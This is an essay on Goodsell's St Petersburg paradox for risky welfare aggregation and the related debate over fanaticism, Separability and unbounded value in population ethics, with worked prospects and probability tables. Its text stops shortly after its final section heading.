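# Zachary Goodsell's St Petersburg paradox and the debate over fanaticism and infinite prospects

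## Goodsell's proof that Anteriority conflicts with Dominance

Welfare aggregation is the part of ethics that studies how the good of separate people determines which situations are better overall. Risk complicates this, because a choice often fixes only the chances that various people will exist and that their lives will go well. In *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, the philosopher Zachary Goodsell (2020) proved that Anteriority, an attractive principle about such choices, contradicts Dominance, a basic rule of decision theory, once a gamble can have infinitely many possible outcomes. The journal *Analysis* published the seven-page paper the following year (Goodsell 2021).

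In this literature, an outcome is one complete way things might turn out, including who exists and how well each life goes. A prospect assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and each state has a probability. If a coin toss decides whether Cleo or Dan is born, the prospect assigns a history with Cleo to one result of the toss and a history with Dan to the other.

The St Petersburg prospect comes from a gambling puzzle that Nicolaus Bernoulli raised in 1713, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. In the usual version, someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads, and the player wins 2^n dollars if that happens on toss n. So there is a 1/2 chance of 2 dollars, a 1/4 chance of 4, and so on. Every possible prize is finite, but the expectation (the sum of each prize times its probability) is 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which exceeds every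 finite number. Anyone who maximises expected value should therefore pay any finite price for a ticket, even though it returns only 2 dollars half the time.

Goodsell calls Stochastic Dominance simply Dominance. Under this rule, a prospect is at least as good as another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and better if it is also more likely to reach some level. A 1/2 chance of saving three people is better than a 1/2 chance of saving two, whether or not the same coin settles both rescues. Statewise Dominance applies to fewer cases, ranking one prospect above another only when the first turns out better in every state. Hong and Russell (2024) remark in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation* that comparing uncertain prospects can be hard, but should be easy when one already knows which will turn out better.

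Much of the later interest in the proof comes from a debate that Goodsell's paper does not mention. Fanaticism is the view that for any finite good and any positive probability, there is a finite good so large that getting it with that probability is better than getting the first good for certain. In an example from Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, a fanatic holds that a one-in-a-million chance of saving enough lives is better than saving one life for certain. Some philosophers defend fanaticism, including Kowalczyk, whose version in *Saving Fanaticism* covers only rescues. Jeffrey Sanford Russell used Goodsell's result against one of the arguments for fanaticism.

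### Anteriority and who accepts it

According to Anteriority, two prospects are equally good if they give each possible person the same chance of existing and, given existence, the same chances of each welfare level. In the earlier example of Cleo and Dan, a coin toss determines which of them is born in one prospect, and whether both or neither are born in the other. Cleo and Dan each have a 1/2 chance of existing in both prospects. If their lives would be equally good in both cases, Anteriority implies that the two prospects are equally good.

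Anteriority comes from McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), who use it in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* as one of three axioms to generalise John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem in support of utilitarianism. They describe it as a very weak form of Pareto indifference. Ordinary Pareto indifference applies whenever two prospects are equally good for each person, so applying it requires some view about how good various gambles are for people. Anteriority requires no such view, because it applies only when each person's chances are the same in both prospects.

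Totalists, who identify the value of an outcome with the sum of everyone's welfare, can easily derive Anteriority. The expected total is the sum of each person's expected welfare, which depends only on that person's chances. Prioritarians hold that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. On the standard account, they convert each person's welfare into a number that rises more slowly at higher levels and then add up the converted numbers, so they can derive Anteriority in the same way. McCarthy, in *The Priority View*, accordingly places Anteriority in the core of both theories. The two theories disagree when a gamble and a sure thing are equally good for the only person around, because prioritarians then rank the sure thing higher overall. Anteriority does not apply there, because the person's chances differ. Goodsell adds that those who deny that existing can be better or worse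 for someone than never existing can also accept Anteriority.

Ex post egalitarians reject Anteriority. Suppose one coin flip gives two people either both a good life or both a bad one, while another gives one of them the good life and the other the bad. Each person has the same half chance of a good life in both cases, but these egalitarians prefer the first because it never produces inequality. They could still accept a version of Anteriority restricted to prospects in which no outcome contains any inequality. Goodsell's proof also works against that version if one premise is slightly strengthened.

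### The six prospects

Goodsell relies on four auxiliary premises, including Mix-and-Match, Transitivity, and Pairwise Anonymity. Under Mix-and-Match, there are infinitely many possible people, and any finite number of them, at any welfare levels, make up the whole population of some outcome. Mix-and-Match also implies that for any list of outcomes with positive probabilities that sum to one, some prospect yields those outcomes with those probabilities. Transitivity covers only the relation "equally good": if X and Y are equally good, and Y and Z are equally good, then X and Z are equally good. Under Pairwise Anonymity, replacing one person with another at the same welfare level doesn't change the value of an outcome.

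The last premise, Addition Comparability, requires only that for at least one finite population and one welfare level, adding two people at that level makes things either better or worse. Goodsell defends this by arguing that if the world turned out to hold two extra people with horrific lives, you would surely think it worse than you had supposed. You can think so without claiming that the two would have been better off never existing.

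The proof works for any suitable starting population, but it is easiest to follow if we start with an empty world and add only good lives, all equally good. (If the added lives are terrible instead, the final comparison reverses and the contradiction remains.) The proof uses two infinite sequences of possible people, the i-people and the j-people, with no one in both.

In prospect (A) someone tosses a coin until it lands tails. If that happens on toss n, the first 2^n i-people come to exist and nobody else does. This is a St Petersburg gamble with lives for prizes. The next four prospects add a second fair coin, and what follows depends on how it lands:

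| Prospect | Second coin heads | Second coin tails |
|---|---|---|
| (B) | first 2^n i-people | first 2^n i-people |
| (C) | first 2^n i-people | first 2^n j-people |
| (D) | nobody | first 2^n i-people and first 2^n j-people |
| (E) | nobody | first 2^(n+1) i-people |

(A) and (B) are equally good by Dominance, since the second coin changes nothing and each outcome keeps its probability. We can turn (B) into (C) by swapping i-people for j-people one at a time. Each swap leaves the outcome equally good by Pairwise Anonymity, and each outcome needs only finitely many swaps, so by Transitivity the final outcomes are as good as the originals. (B) and (C) are therefore equally good by Dominance.

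The step from (C) to (D) is the one that uses Anteriority. The j-people exist in the same circumstances in both prospects. The i-people exist only if the second coin lands heads in (C) and only if it lands tails in (D), and the two outcomes are equally likely. For example, the fifth i-person also needs the first coin to last at least three tosses, which has a 1/4 chance, so their chance of existing is 1/8 in both prospects. The same calculation works for everybody in the queue, and everybody who exists has the same welfare, so by Anteriority (C) and (D) are equally good.

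In (E), the next 2^n i-people replace the j-people, which Pairwise Anonymity and Dominance again permit. Finally, (F) combines the cases in (E) where nobody exists, whose total probability is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ... = 1/2. By Dominance, (E) and (F) are equally good.

Now set (F) beside (A):

| Chance | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in (A) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | ... |
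| Lives in (F) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | ... |

(F) differs from (A) only in replacing a 1/2 chance of two good lives with a 1/2 chance of nobody. Two such lives are better than none by Addition Comparability, so (A) is strictly better than (F) by Dominance. But (A) and (F) are equally good by Transitivity, which is a contradiction. (C) has the same numbers as (A), and (D) has the same numbers as (F), so the loss occurs between (C) and (D), where each individual's chances stay fixed.

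### Why the coin must have no last toss

It is fair to ask where the missing lives went. A capped version of the game, which is not in Goodsell's paper, makes the bookkeeping visible. Suppose the tossing stops after three tosses, and nobody comes to exist if none of them lands tails. The chances are then:

| Lives | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped (C) | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
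| Capped (D) | 9/16 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

Capped (D) replaces the 1/2 chance of two lives with a 1/16 chance of sixteen. Each chance is worth one life in expectation, so both prospects have the same expectation of three lives. Dominance does not rank them, because (C) is more likely to produce at least two lives but only (D) can produce sixteen.

With a cap of N tosses the exchange is the same, except that the compensation is a 1/2^(N+1) chance of 2^(N+1) lives, which is worth one life however high the cap. With no cap there is no last toss, and so no outcome in which the compensation could arrive. (D) therefore loses its two lives without compensation. Dominance still distinguishes the two prospects, but their expectations are now both infinite. Anteriority looked so safe for totalists and prioritarians because adding up each person's expectation gave the expected total, and that total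 can no longer be used to tell the prospects apart.

So the proof depends on infinitely many possible outcomes, but not on infinite populations, since every outcome in the chain contains finitely many people. Nor does it assume unbounded value, though Goodsell acknowledges its kinship with puzzles about unbounded value, such as those of Russell and Yoaav Isaacs. The usual solution to St Petersburg problems is to put a ceiling on value, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that the economist Kenneth Arrow recommended bounded utility for that reason. A ceiling doesn't block this proof. The value of extra lives could level off almost completely after the second, and (A) would still dominate (F), because the comparison requires only that two good lives be better than none.

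A ceiling on value makes the conflict with Anteriority worse. Suppose someone ranks prospects by the expectation of f, where f(n) is the value of n good lives and f(0) = 0. If a coin toss decides whether Cleo or Dan gets a good life, the prospect has value f(1). If it decides whether both do or neither does, the prospect has value f(2)/2. Each person has the same chance in both prospects, so Anteriority makes them equally good, and f(2) = 2f(1). The same reasoning with two groups of n people gives f(2n) = 2f(n). Value therefore doubles whenever the population does, so f has no upper bound. Anyone who ranks prospects by the expectation of a bounded f must violate Anteriority, even in cases with one coin toss and a modest number of people.

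### Which premise to give up

Goodsell calls the claim that (C) and (D) have equal value "by far the weakest link" and concludes that we must reject Anteriority. The argument is largely by elimination, so it is only as strong as the case for each of the other premises.

Pairwise Anonymity seems hard to deny. The i-people and j-people in the proof can be exactly alike, so one can't justify preferring (B) to (C) by saying that the i-people are more valuable. If someone grants that the outcomes are equally good and still prefers (B), it is unclear which feature of (B) they could be responding to. Transitivity is no easier to deny, since one would have to accept that each of the six prospects is exactly as good as its neighbour while the two at the ends are not equally good. Rejecting Addition Comparability means holding that no two extra lives, ecstatic or agonising, ever make any finite world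 better or worse, which gives up most of what population ethics is about.

It is more tempting to reject Mix-and-Match. The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey complained that anyone who offers the St Petersburg game is a liar, since no bank is that large, and one might add that no planet has room for 2^n people for every n. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that an idealised game can still be worth evaluating, and that even a tiny credence in the offer being genuine makes the expectation infinite again. Also, if every prospect had only finitely many outcomes, each with a finite population, then only finitely many people would have a chance of existing in any prospect. Anteriority would survive only because the problem cases had been excluded, and it would be no stronger than the restricted principle that Goodsell falls back on anyway.

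The remaining option is to give up Dominance. Goodsell defends it by arguing that the value of a prospect derives solely from the values of its possible outcomes and their probabilities, and that these unanimously favour the dominating prospect. A defender of Anteriority can similarly argue that value derives solely from what a prospect offers each person, and that (C) and (D) offer each person the same. Stated this abstractly, the two arguments look about equally good. McCarthy and colleagues also leave room for overall rankings that violate Dominance. They show that, given completeness and a continuity condition, rankings built on their axioms respect stochastic dominance only if individuals' prospects are evaluated by expected utility theory.

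The comparison of (A) with (F) is the deciding reason to reject Anteriority rather than Dominance. Someone who keeps the rest of the chain but drops the strict half of Dominance must say that a 1/2 chance of two good lives, with everything else held fixed, adds no value. Someone who drops the weak half must rank some prospects differently even though they have the same probabilities of equally good outcomes. Both claims seem harder to believe than that Anteriority has exceptions.

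The exceptions are still uncomfortable, because (C) is now strictly better than (D) even though no possible person has a greater chance of existing, or of a better life, in (C). Goodsell accepts this. He presents the choice in a case called Planetary Prospects, which also poses a problem for Separability, the principle that unaffected distant events never change which local prospect is better.

### Finite Anteriority

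Goodsell's suggested replacement, Finite Anteriority, restricts Anteriority to prospects in which only finitely many possible people have a chance of existing. The proof does not refute Finite Anteriority, which does not apply to (C) because everyone in both endless queues has some chance of existing.

McCarthy and colleagues had imposed that restriction from the start, with a different example in mind. In their example, one person is picked at random from a continuum of possible people, one for each real number between 0 and 1, and brought into existence. Each possible person has probability zero of existing, just as if it were certain that nobody would exist, but somebody will exist. They thought it natural to reject Anteriority in this case. Because of the restriction, their theorem survives Goodsell's proof. One could have attributed the problem in their example to the oddities of probability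 zero, but that explanation doesn't work for Goodsell's queues, in which everyone has a positive chance of existing.

Most of the classic problems in population ethics involve finitely many people, so Finite Anteriority would be enough for nearly everything people wanted from the full principle. Goodsell questions what could justify it. An argument for Finite Anteriority that supports Anteriority equally well must contain a mistake, since Anteriority is false. The original argument has this problem because it relies on two prospects looking the same from every person's point of view, regardless of how many people there are. The totalist has a better argument, because expectations add up reliably when there are finitely many people and each person's expectation is finite.

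Goodsell shows why that proviso matters with an example inspired by one from Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane. Ann and Bob will certainly exist, and nobody else will. A coin again determines n, and each value of n has probability 1/2^n. In prospect (I), both get welfare 2^n. In prospect (II), a second coin picks one of them to get 2^(n+1), and the other gets 2.

| Chance | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | ... |
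|---|---|---|---|---|
| (I): each person | 2 | 4 | 8 | ... |
| (I): total | 4 | 8 | 16 | ... |
| (II): lucky person | 4 | 8 | 16 | ... |
| (II): other person | 2 | 2 | 2 | ... |
| (II): total | 6 | 10 | 18 | ... |

In (II) Ann has a 1/2 chance of getting 2, a 1/4 chance of getting 4, a 1/8 chance of getting 8, and so on. She has the same chances in (I), and Bob's chances match hers in both, so the prospects are equally good by Finite Anteriority. But a totalist ranks totals of 6, 10, 18 and so on above totals of 4, 8, 16 and so on, so (II) is strictly better by Dominance. Replacing Dominance with Statewise Dominance doesn't avoid the conflict, because if the same first coin governs both prospects, the total in (II) is higher by exactly 2 however the coin lands. The conflict arises here with two people and unlimited stakes, whereas the earlier one involved infinitely many people with identical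 lives.

Goodsell lists two ways out, though he doesn't claim they are the only ones. We could deny totalism even when the population is fixed, or deny that welfare levels increase forever, for instance by limiting how good or bad a single life can be. This limit applies to each life, not to the value of the whole world, so it is compatible with the endless doubling that Anteriority requires of f.

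The 2020 paper says that Finite Anteriority is consistent with the other premises, but omits the proof because it is too involved. Goodsell later gave a proof for the case where individual welfare is bounded. Suppose everyone's utility is on a scale from 0 to 1, and a finite population's utility is the sum of its members' utilities. If at most N people could exist, the total lies between 0 and N, so its expectation is finite and equals the sum of the individual expectations. Two prospects that give each person the same chances then have the same expected total, so an overall ranking that follows expected totals wherever they exist satisfies Finite Anteriority. The ranking must also cover prospects with no finite expectation, such as (A), and Goodsell had a consistent theory of unbounded utility that could rank them.

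However, the theory assigns every outcome a finite utility, so it fits infinite populations poorly. Under Finite Anteriority and Pairwise Anonymity, overall utility grows without limit as happy people are added, so one would expect infinitely many of them to be worth more than any finite amount. Goodsell left the right theory for infinite populations to further work. The strategy for proving consistency extends to unlimited individual welfare if Finite Anteriority covers only prospects in which each person's utility has an expectation. This restriction excludes (I) and (II), where Ann and Bob each face their own St Petersburg gamble.

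## Beckstead and Thomas's argument for fanaticism and Russell's reply

Fanaticism is hard to believe, but so are the alternatives. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of the value of prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Recklessness is their name for fanaticism. A timid theory sometimes permits you to turn down an arbitrarily large increase in a payoff to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

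Beckstead and Thomas start with a deathbed story. God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 trades you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is below one in 10^21, and you die that night.

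If every trade is an improvement, then by transitivity the last ticket is better than the first, which is recklessness. A transitive theory can avoid recklessness only by implying that at least one trade is no improvement, however much the devil raises the prize, which is timidity. The easiest way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value. Near the ceiling, even a vastly bigger payoff is worth hardly any more, so it can't justify the extra risk. For anyone who ranks prospects by expected value, timidity and a ceiling on value are equivalent.

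Beckstead and Thomas find both recklessness and timidity implausible and describe the problems with each. They say little about non-transitivity, and Russell also assumes transitivity throughout.

### Lives in a distant galaxy

One problem with timidity is that it makes distant events matter in strange ways. Suppose a big project has a 0.8 chance of creating 1,000 happy lives, and a small project has a 0.1 chance of creating 100. The big project is obviously better. Now suppose that 100 happy people, whom you can't affect, will also come to exist in another galaxy in exactly the cases where the big project would succeed.

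| Chance | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big project | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Small project | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Distant lives | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Big project + distant lives | 1,100 | 0 | 0 |
| Small project + distant lives | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Counting everybody, you now choose between a 0.8 chance of 1,100 lives and a 0.9 chance of 100. If the distant people don't affect which project is better, the 0.8 chance of 1,100 must be better.

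The same reasoning supports another trade. A 0.7 chance of 10,000 local lives is clearly better than a 0.1 chance of 1,100. If, under both options, 1,100 distant lives also exist in the states where the first option would produce the 10,000, then a 0.7 chance of 11,100 lives is better than a 0.8 chance of 1,100. Repeating such trades in smaller steps can bring the probability as close to zero as you like while the population grows. By transitivity, a tiny chance of an enormous population is then better than a certain 100 lives.

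Beckstead and Thomas use more lopsided numbers, with the better project offering a trillion times as many lives at a trillion times the probability. In some such case, a timid theory still implies that this project isn't better once the distant lives exist. Francis retells the case in *Summary*, making the distant lives depend on whether someone in the other galaxy tries to save them. News of that attempt would therefore change a timid person's mind about an easy choice at home.

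Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, identifies Separability as the general principle behind this reasoning. According to Separability, for any prospects X, Y and B, X is better than Y if and only if X + B is better than Y + B, where B describes what happens far away. If the number of happy lives is all that matters, Separability implies fanaticism, given only that a much higher chance of many more lives is better than a much lower chance of fewer.

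### Planetary Prospects

Goodsell had already described a case in which distant events matter whether or not one is timid. God tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and notes the number of tosses, n. God then presses one of two buttons, red or blue, at random. Neither button does anything unless it is rigged. You have to rig one of them so that pressing it creates 2^n people on Jupiter. The representative of Saturn is about to rig the blue one so that pressing it creates 2^n people on Saturn.

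| | God presses red | God presses blue |
|---|---|---|
| You rig red | 2^n Jovians | 2^n Saturnians |
| You rig blue | nobody | 2^n Jovians and 2^n Saturnians |

These are prospects (C) and (D) from Goodsell's proof, so if the lives are good, Dominance implies that you should rig the red button. Every possible Jovian has the same chance of existing either way, and you can't affect the Saturnians. The only reason to prefer red is that Saturn's representative is using blue.

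Goodsell uses this case to challenge a well-known objection to averagism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare. Derek Parfit pointed out that, on a version of averagism, whether it is good to have children depends on how many ancient Egyptians there were and how well they lived. Parfit thought this absurd, since Egyptology can't be relevant to that decision. By the same reasoning, events on Saturn should be irrelevant to what you do on Jupiter, but in Planetary Prospects they are relevant. The case can also be set in Egypt. In that version, God tossed the coin and pressed the button long ago, Ramesses II faced the choice that Saturn's representative faces, and any Egyptians who came to exist as a result lived cut off from the rest of history. Goodsell concludes that Parfit's objection is not decisive.

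I don't think this frees averagists from the problem, but that judgement is about a narrower principle than the one Goodsell attacks.

 

Averagism makes the Egyptians matter even if their number and welfare are known exactly, whereas the problem in Planetary Prospects comes from a correlation between two gambles. One can therefore accept Goodsell's verdict and still hold Background Independence, which says that a distant population never matters if there is no uncertainty about it. Russell notes that this principle is consistent with Stochastic Dominance even if only the number of happy lives matters. Averagism violates Background Independence, so Parfit's objection still holds in a narrower form.

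Planetary Prospects also refutes Separability, although Goodsell's paper doesn't mention the principle and the argument here is a reconstruction. If we leave out Saturn, rigging red and rigging blue each give a 1/2 chance that 2^n Jovians exist. The two options have the same probabilities of equally good outcomes, so by Dominance they are equally good. Adding the same Saturnian gamble to both makes rigging red strictly better, which Separability forbids. This argument doesn't use Anteriority. Wilkinson uses an example with the same structure when restating Russell's objection.

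### Russell's proof

Russell's own proof uses three lotteries. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2009) proved the original result in *Preference for equivalent random variables*, while studying what happens if utility has no upper bound. Russell credits Goodsell with applying the result to population ethics, and describes the new version as a minor modification of their proofs.

Lottery W is a St Petersburg gamble with prizes of 2^n happy lives. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities as W, but every prize is one life smaller, so each lottery gives a 1/2 chance of 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7, and so on. W is clearly better than both X and Y. A sum such as X + W represents one lottery here and the other in a distant galaxy. By Separability, W + W is better than X + W, which is better than X + Y.

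The probabilities don't determine which tosses lead to which prizes, and Russell uses this freedom to add a bonus coin. The bonus coin doesn't affect W's payoff. If it lands heads, X yields one life and Y yields one life fewer than twice W's payoff. If it lands tails, X and Y swap payoffs.

| Bonus coin, deciding toss | H, 1 | H, 2 | H, 3 | ... | T, 1 | T, 2 | T, 3 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
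| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | ... | 2 | 4 | 8 | ... |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | ... | 3 | 7 | 15 | ... |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | ... | 1 | 1 | 1 | ... |
| X + Y | 4 | 8 | 16 | ... | 4 | 8 | 16 | ... |
| W + W | 4 | 8 | 16 | ... | 4 | 8 | 16 | ... |

X and Y still have the right probabilities, but X + Y now equals W + W in every state. Separability therefore makes W + W better than something exactly as good as itself. (X and Y are what Ann and Bob receive in Goodsell's prospect (II), less 1 each, with galaxies in place of people.)

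W can be a whole life better than X without this showing up in the totals. The state-by-state differences, W minus X, are 1, 3, 7 and so on if the bonus coin lands heads, and −1, −3, −7 and so on if it lands tails. If the lotteries had finite expectations, these differences would have to average one life in W's favour. Here the gains and the losses each have an infinite expectation, so the differences have no average.

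To defend the claim that W is better than X, Russell introduces another lottery, X′, which uses the same tosses as W and always yields one life fewer. W therefore turns out better than X′ however the coins land. Each outcome has the same probability under X′ as under X, so X′ and X are equally good by a principle that Russell calls Stochastic Equivalence.

Seidenfeld and colleagues drew the opposite lesson, that prospects with the same probabilities of the same outcomes can differ in value. Russell is open to this in special cases. An ideally sharp dart has zero probability of hitting a given point, but a prospect that spares a child malaria if the dart hits it may be better than one that spares nobody. This exception doesn't cover X and X′, because every prize in them has a positive probability. X and X′ are the same game, except that X counts the bonus coin as its first toss. Anyone who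 denies that they are equally good must hold that it matters morally which coin starts the game.

### Modest and dramatic violations

Beckstead and Thomas say in a note that modest violations of Separability might be acceptable, and that their complaint is about the "particular dramatic violations to which timidity leads". This remark was not a reply to Russell, whose *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) already quotes it from a 2020 version of their paper. The published version doesn't mention Russell, Goodsell or Seidenfeld and colleagues in its notes, acknowledgements or reference list.

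Russell is unsure what separates a modest violation of Separability from a dramatic one, and grants that it might fail elsewhere but hold in the cases that Beckstead and Thomas need. But if Separability is false, what is better depends in strange ways on distant events, and Russell thinks this should make us much less confident in our judgements about particular cases.

This inference isn't automatic, since a principle can fail in exotic cases and remain reliable in ordinary ones. But a change to Russell's numbers shows that the size of the local difference can't distinguish the two kinds of violation. Let W yield 10^n lives. Let X yield nothing if the bonus coin lands heads and 2 × 10^n lives if it lands tails, and let Y do the reverse. Then X + Y still equals W + W in every state.

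| Chance | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in W | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | ... |
| Lives in X, and in Y | 0 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | ... |

W now gives at least five times as many lives as X at every level of luck, but Separability still fails. If the prizes grew by a factor of two trillion with each toss, W would give at least a trillion times as many. A defender of the distant-galaxy argument would do better to point out that these lotteries have infinitely many possible outcomes, while the two projects have only a few.

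### Simple Separability

Russell considers Simple Separability, which applies only to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. This principle is consistent with Stochastic Dominance and strong enough to yield fanaticism. Russell's proof doesn't need a chain of trades. For example, we can compare a certain 100 local lives with a 0.1 chance of 1,100. We then add a distant population that is empty if the gamble succeeds, and otherwise contains 100, 200, 300 and so on up to 1,000 people, with a 0.09 chance of each.

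| Chance | 0.1 | 0.09 each |
|---|---|---|
| Sure thing | 100 | 100 |
| Long shot | 1,100 | 0 |
| Distant lives | 0 | 100, 200, ..., 1,000 |
| Sure thing + distant lives | 100 | 200, 300, ..., 1,100 |
| Long shot + distant lives | 1,100 | 100, 200, ..., 1,000 |

Under either option, the total ranges from 100 to 1,100. The long shot only moves 0.01 of probability from the lowest total to the highest, so it is better by Stochastic Dominance. By Simple Separability, it is also better without the distant population. The same construction works for a one-in-a-million chance with a prize of just over 100 million lives.

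It is hard to find a reason to believe Simple Separability that isn't also a reason to believe Separability. The natural reason is that whatever is the same on both options can't affect which is better, and this applies however many outcomes are possible. Finite Anteriority has the same problem. Totalists who maximise expected value do have a suitable reason, because the distant lives add the same finite amount to both expectations and cancel out. But they are already fanatics, so they don't need the argument.

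Wilkinson adds that Simple Separability doesn't do what people wanted Separability to do, because it allows a choice today to depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played a St Petersburg game. Realistic uncertainty about distant events may also cover infinitely many possibilities, and then the principle would not apply to most actual decisions. Wilkinson prefers to require that the distant events be probabilistically independent of the local ones, which they are not in the two-project case or on Saturn.

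### Giving up Compensation

The arguments so far have assumed that only the number of happy lives matters, not where they are. Russell shows that a weaker assumption, Compensation, is enough for both results. Compensation is the assumption that if you removed everything good from one part of the world, some improvement elsewhere would exactly make up for it. Together with Stochastic Dominance and Simple Separability, it implies fanaticism. Replacing Simple Separability with full Separability produces a contradiction, so one can keep full Separability by giving up Compensation.

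Russell models such a view by giving each of two galaxies its own utility function with an upper limit, and ranking prospects by the expected sum. Suppose n happy lives in a galaxy contribute n/(n + 1,000), which never reaches 1. With 1,000 happy people in our galaxy and 9,000 in the other, the total is 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. If the people in our galaxy had never existed, no number of people in the other could raise the total to 1.4.

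Separability holds in this model because the expected sum is the expected local utility plus the expected distant utility, so a shared distant prospect cancels out. Russell's contradiction doesn't arise because W + W and X + Y no longer have equal value in every state. When W + W puts two people in each galaxy, X + Y puts one in one galaxy and three in the other, which is worse. The distant-galaxy argument also fails because 1,000 people here and 100 there are no longer equivalent to 1,100 people in one place, so the result of one trade can't be the starting point for the next.

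This preserves Separability, but the model rules out fanaticism because total utility has an upper limit. Russell proves more generally that, given some modest further assumptions, Stochastic Dominance and full Separability imply that fanaticism is false, even though Separability had seemed to support it.

A drawback of this view is that location matters. In the example, 1,000 people in each of two galaxies are worth 1 in total, but all 2,000 in the same galaxy are worth only about 0.67, even if their lives are just as good and they never meet. It is also unclear why galaxies should be the unit. If each half of a galaxy had its own ceiling, the same people would be worth more. People who find Separability attractive because they think distance has no moral importance will find it hard to accept that value depends on location in this way.

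### An argument without distant lives

Beckstead and Thomas have another argument against timidity that Russell's result doesn't affect. It starts with a raffle that has a 0.1 chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 people. An upgraded machine saves 10,000 people, but it has a one per cent failure rate and saves only 999 if it fails. Each further upgrade keeps the same failure rate, but multiplies the number saved when the machine works by ten and lowers the number saved when it fails by one. After 1,000 upgrades, the machine saves 10^1003 people when it works and nobody when it fails, so the chance of saving anyone has dropped from 0.1 to 0.099. If every upgrade is an improvement, the final machine is better than the original despite this small loss of probability.

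A timid theory must reject one of the upgrades and hold that, at that point, saving ten times as many people in 99 per cent of cases doesn't make up for saving one fewer in the rest. This is hard to believe, but anyone who accepts a ceiling on value already believes something very similar. The distant-galaxy argument seemed likely to be more persuasive, because Separability appeals to people with no prior view about enormous payoffs.

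## Wilkinson's argument for fanaticism and the problem of unbounded value

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues from distant events, as Beckstead and Thomas do, but keeps those events probabilistically independent of the local choice. This is the last of Wilkinson's several objections to denying fanaticism.

Wilkinson opens with a choice between two charities. For $2,000, one will certainly save a life by distributing bednets. The other studies how to compute with positronium, an exotic form of matter, and has a minuscule chance of enabling infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Expected value theory favours the research however small the chance. Wilkinson assumes totalism throughout, but wants reasons to favour the research that don't depend on expected value theory.

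One drawback of denying fanaticism is that, as in the devil's trades, someone who denies it must at some point refuse a vastly larger prize to avoid a slight drop in probability. Wilkinson concedes that this drawback may seem minor.

Another problem concerns scale. Suppose someone thinks that a one-in-a-million chance of saving lives, however many, is never better than saving 1,000 for certain. They might still think that such a chance is better than saving one life for certain, if it could save enough lives. But then multiplying the numbers of lives by 1,000 changes the ranking, which is odd for a totalist, who thinks each extra life is worth as much as the last. Alternatively, they might say that the long shot is never better than a certain benefit, however trivial. Then there must be two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than even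 a trivial prize at the higher one. Views that put a ceiling on value have the first problem, and views that ignore all probabilities below a threshold have the second.

### Uncertainty about the Indus Valley

The remaining problems with denying fanaticism involve ancient history. A denier who rejects Background Independence must let what happened in ancient Egypt affect today's choices, even if everyone knows what happened. Wilkinson therefore supposes that the denier accepts Background Independence, then turns to a place we know less about, the Indus Valley of 3300 to 1300 BCE.

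Suppose someone who denies fanaticism thinks a 0.1 chance of any number of happy lives is no better than one happy life for certain. We can measure the value of Indus Valley history in happy lives, using negative numbers if suffering predominated. Suppose its most likely value is zero, and each step away from zero, in either direction, is 5 per cent less likely than the one before. We can then add this uncertain value to one certain happy life, and to a 0.1 chance of 100 happy lives.

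| Chance that the total is at least | −100 | −50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One certain life + background | 99.73% | 96.4% | 53.7% | 4.2% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 chance of 100 lives + background | 99.74% | 96.6% | 56.1% | 13.2% | 5.4% |

For any target total, the gamble is more likely than the certain life to reach it, so the gamble is better by Stochastic Dominance. The certain life makes a difference only if the background falls exactly one short of the target. Winning the gamble makes a difference if the background falls one to 100 short, which is always at least 19 times as likely. Even with a 0.1 chance of winning, the gamble is at least 1.9 times as likely as the certain life to make a difference.

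The same method works for any probability if the prize is big enough and the background is spread out enough. Wilkinson uses a continuous distribution, following the philosopher Christian Tarsney, and Russell uses a discrete one like this. In either case, the background must have no worst possible value. If the worst value were −1,000, only the certain life would guarantee a total of at least −999, and the gamble would no longer dominate.

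Suppose that years of excavation would reveal the true value of the background. Background Independence commits the denier to judging the gamble no better than the certain life, whatever the archaeologists find. But before the excavation, Stochastic Dominance requires the denier to judge the gamble better. Wilkinson finds this irrational, and more absurd than fanaticism. His complaint relies on what Russell calls Negative Reflection, the principle that if X would not be better than Y whatever the answer to a question, then X is not better than Y before the answer is known.

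Wilkinson also doubts that denying fanaticism would change much in practice. Even without fanaticism, Stochastic Dominance can favour long shots given the right background uncertainty, and according to Tarsney, our uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is roughly of that kind. If so, the principle already favours many long shots with probabilities as low as one in a billion, and perhaps lower.

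### Why Goodsell's result does not refute the argument

Wilkinson's argument has no correlation like the one between Saturn and Jupiter, and Background Independence excludes uncertain backgrounds altogether.

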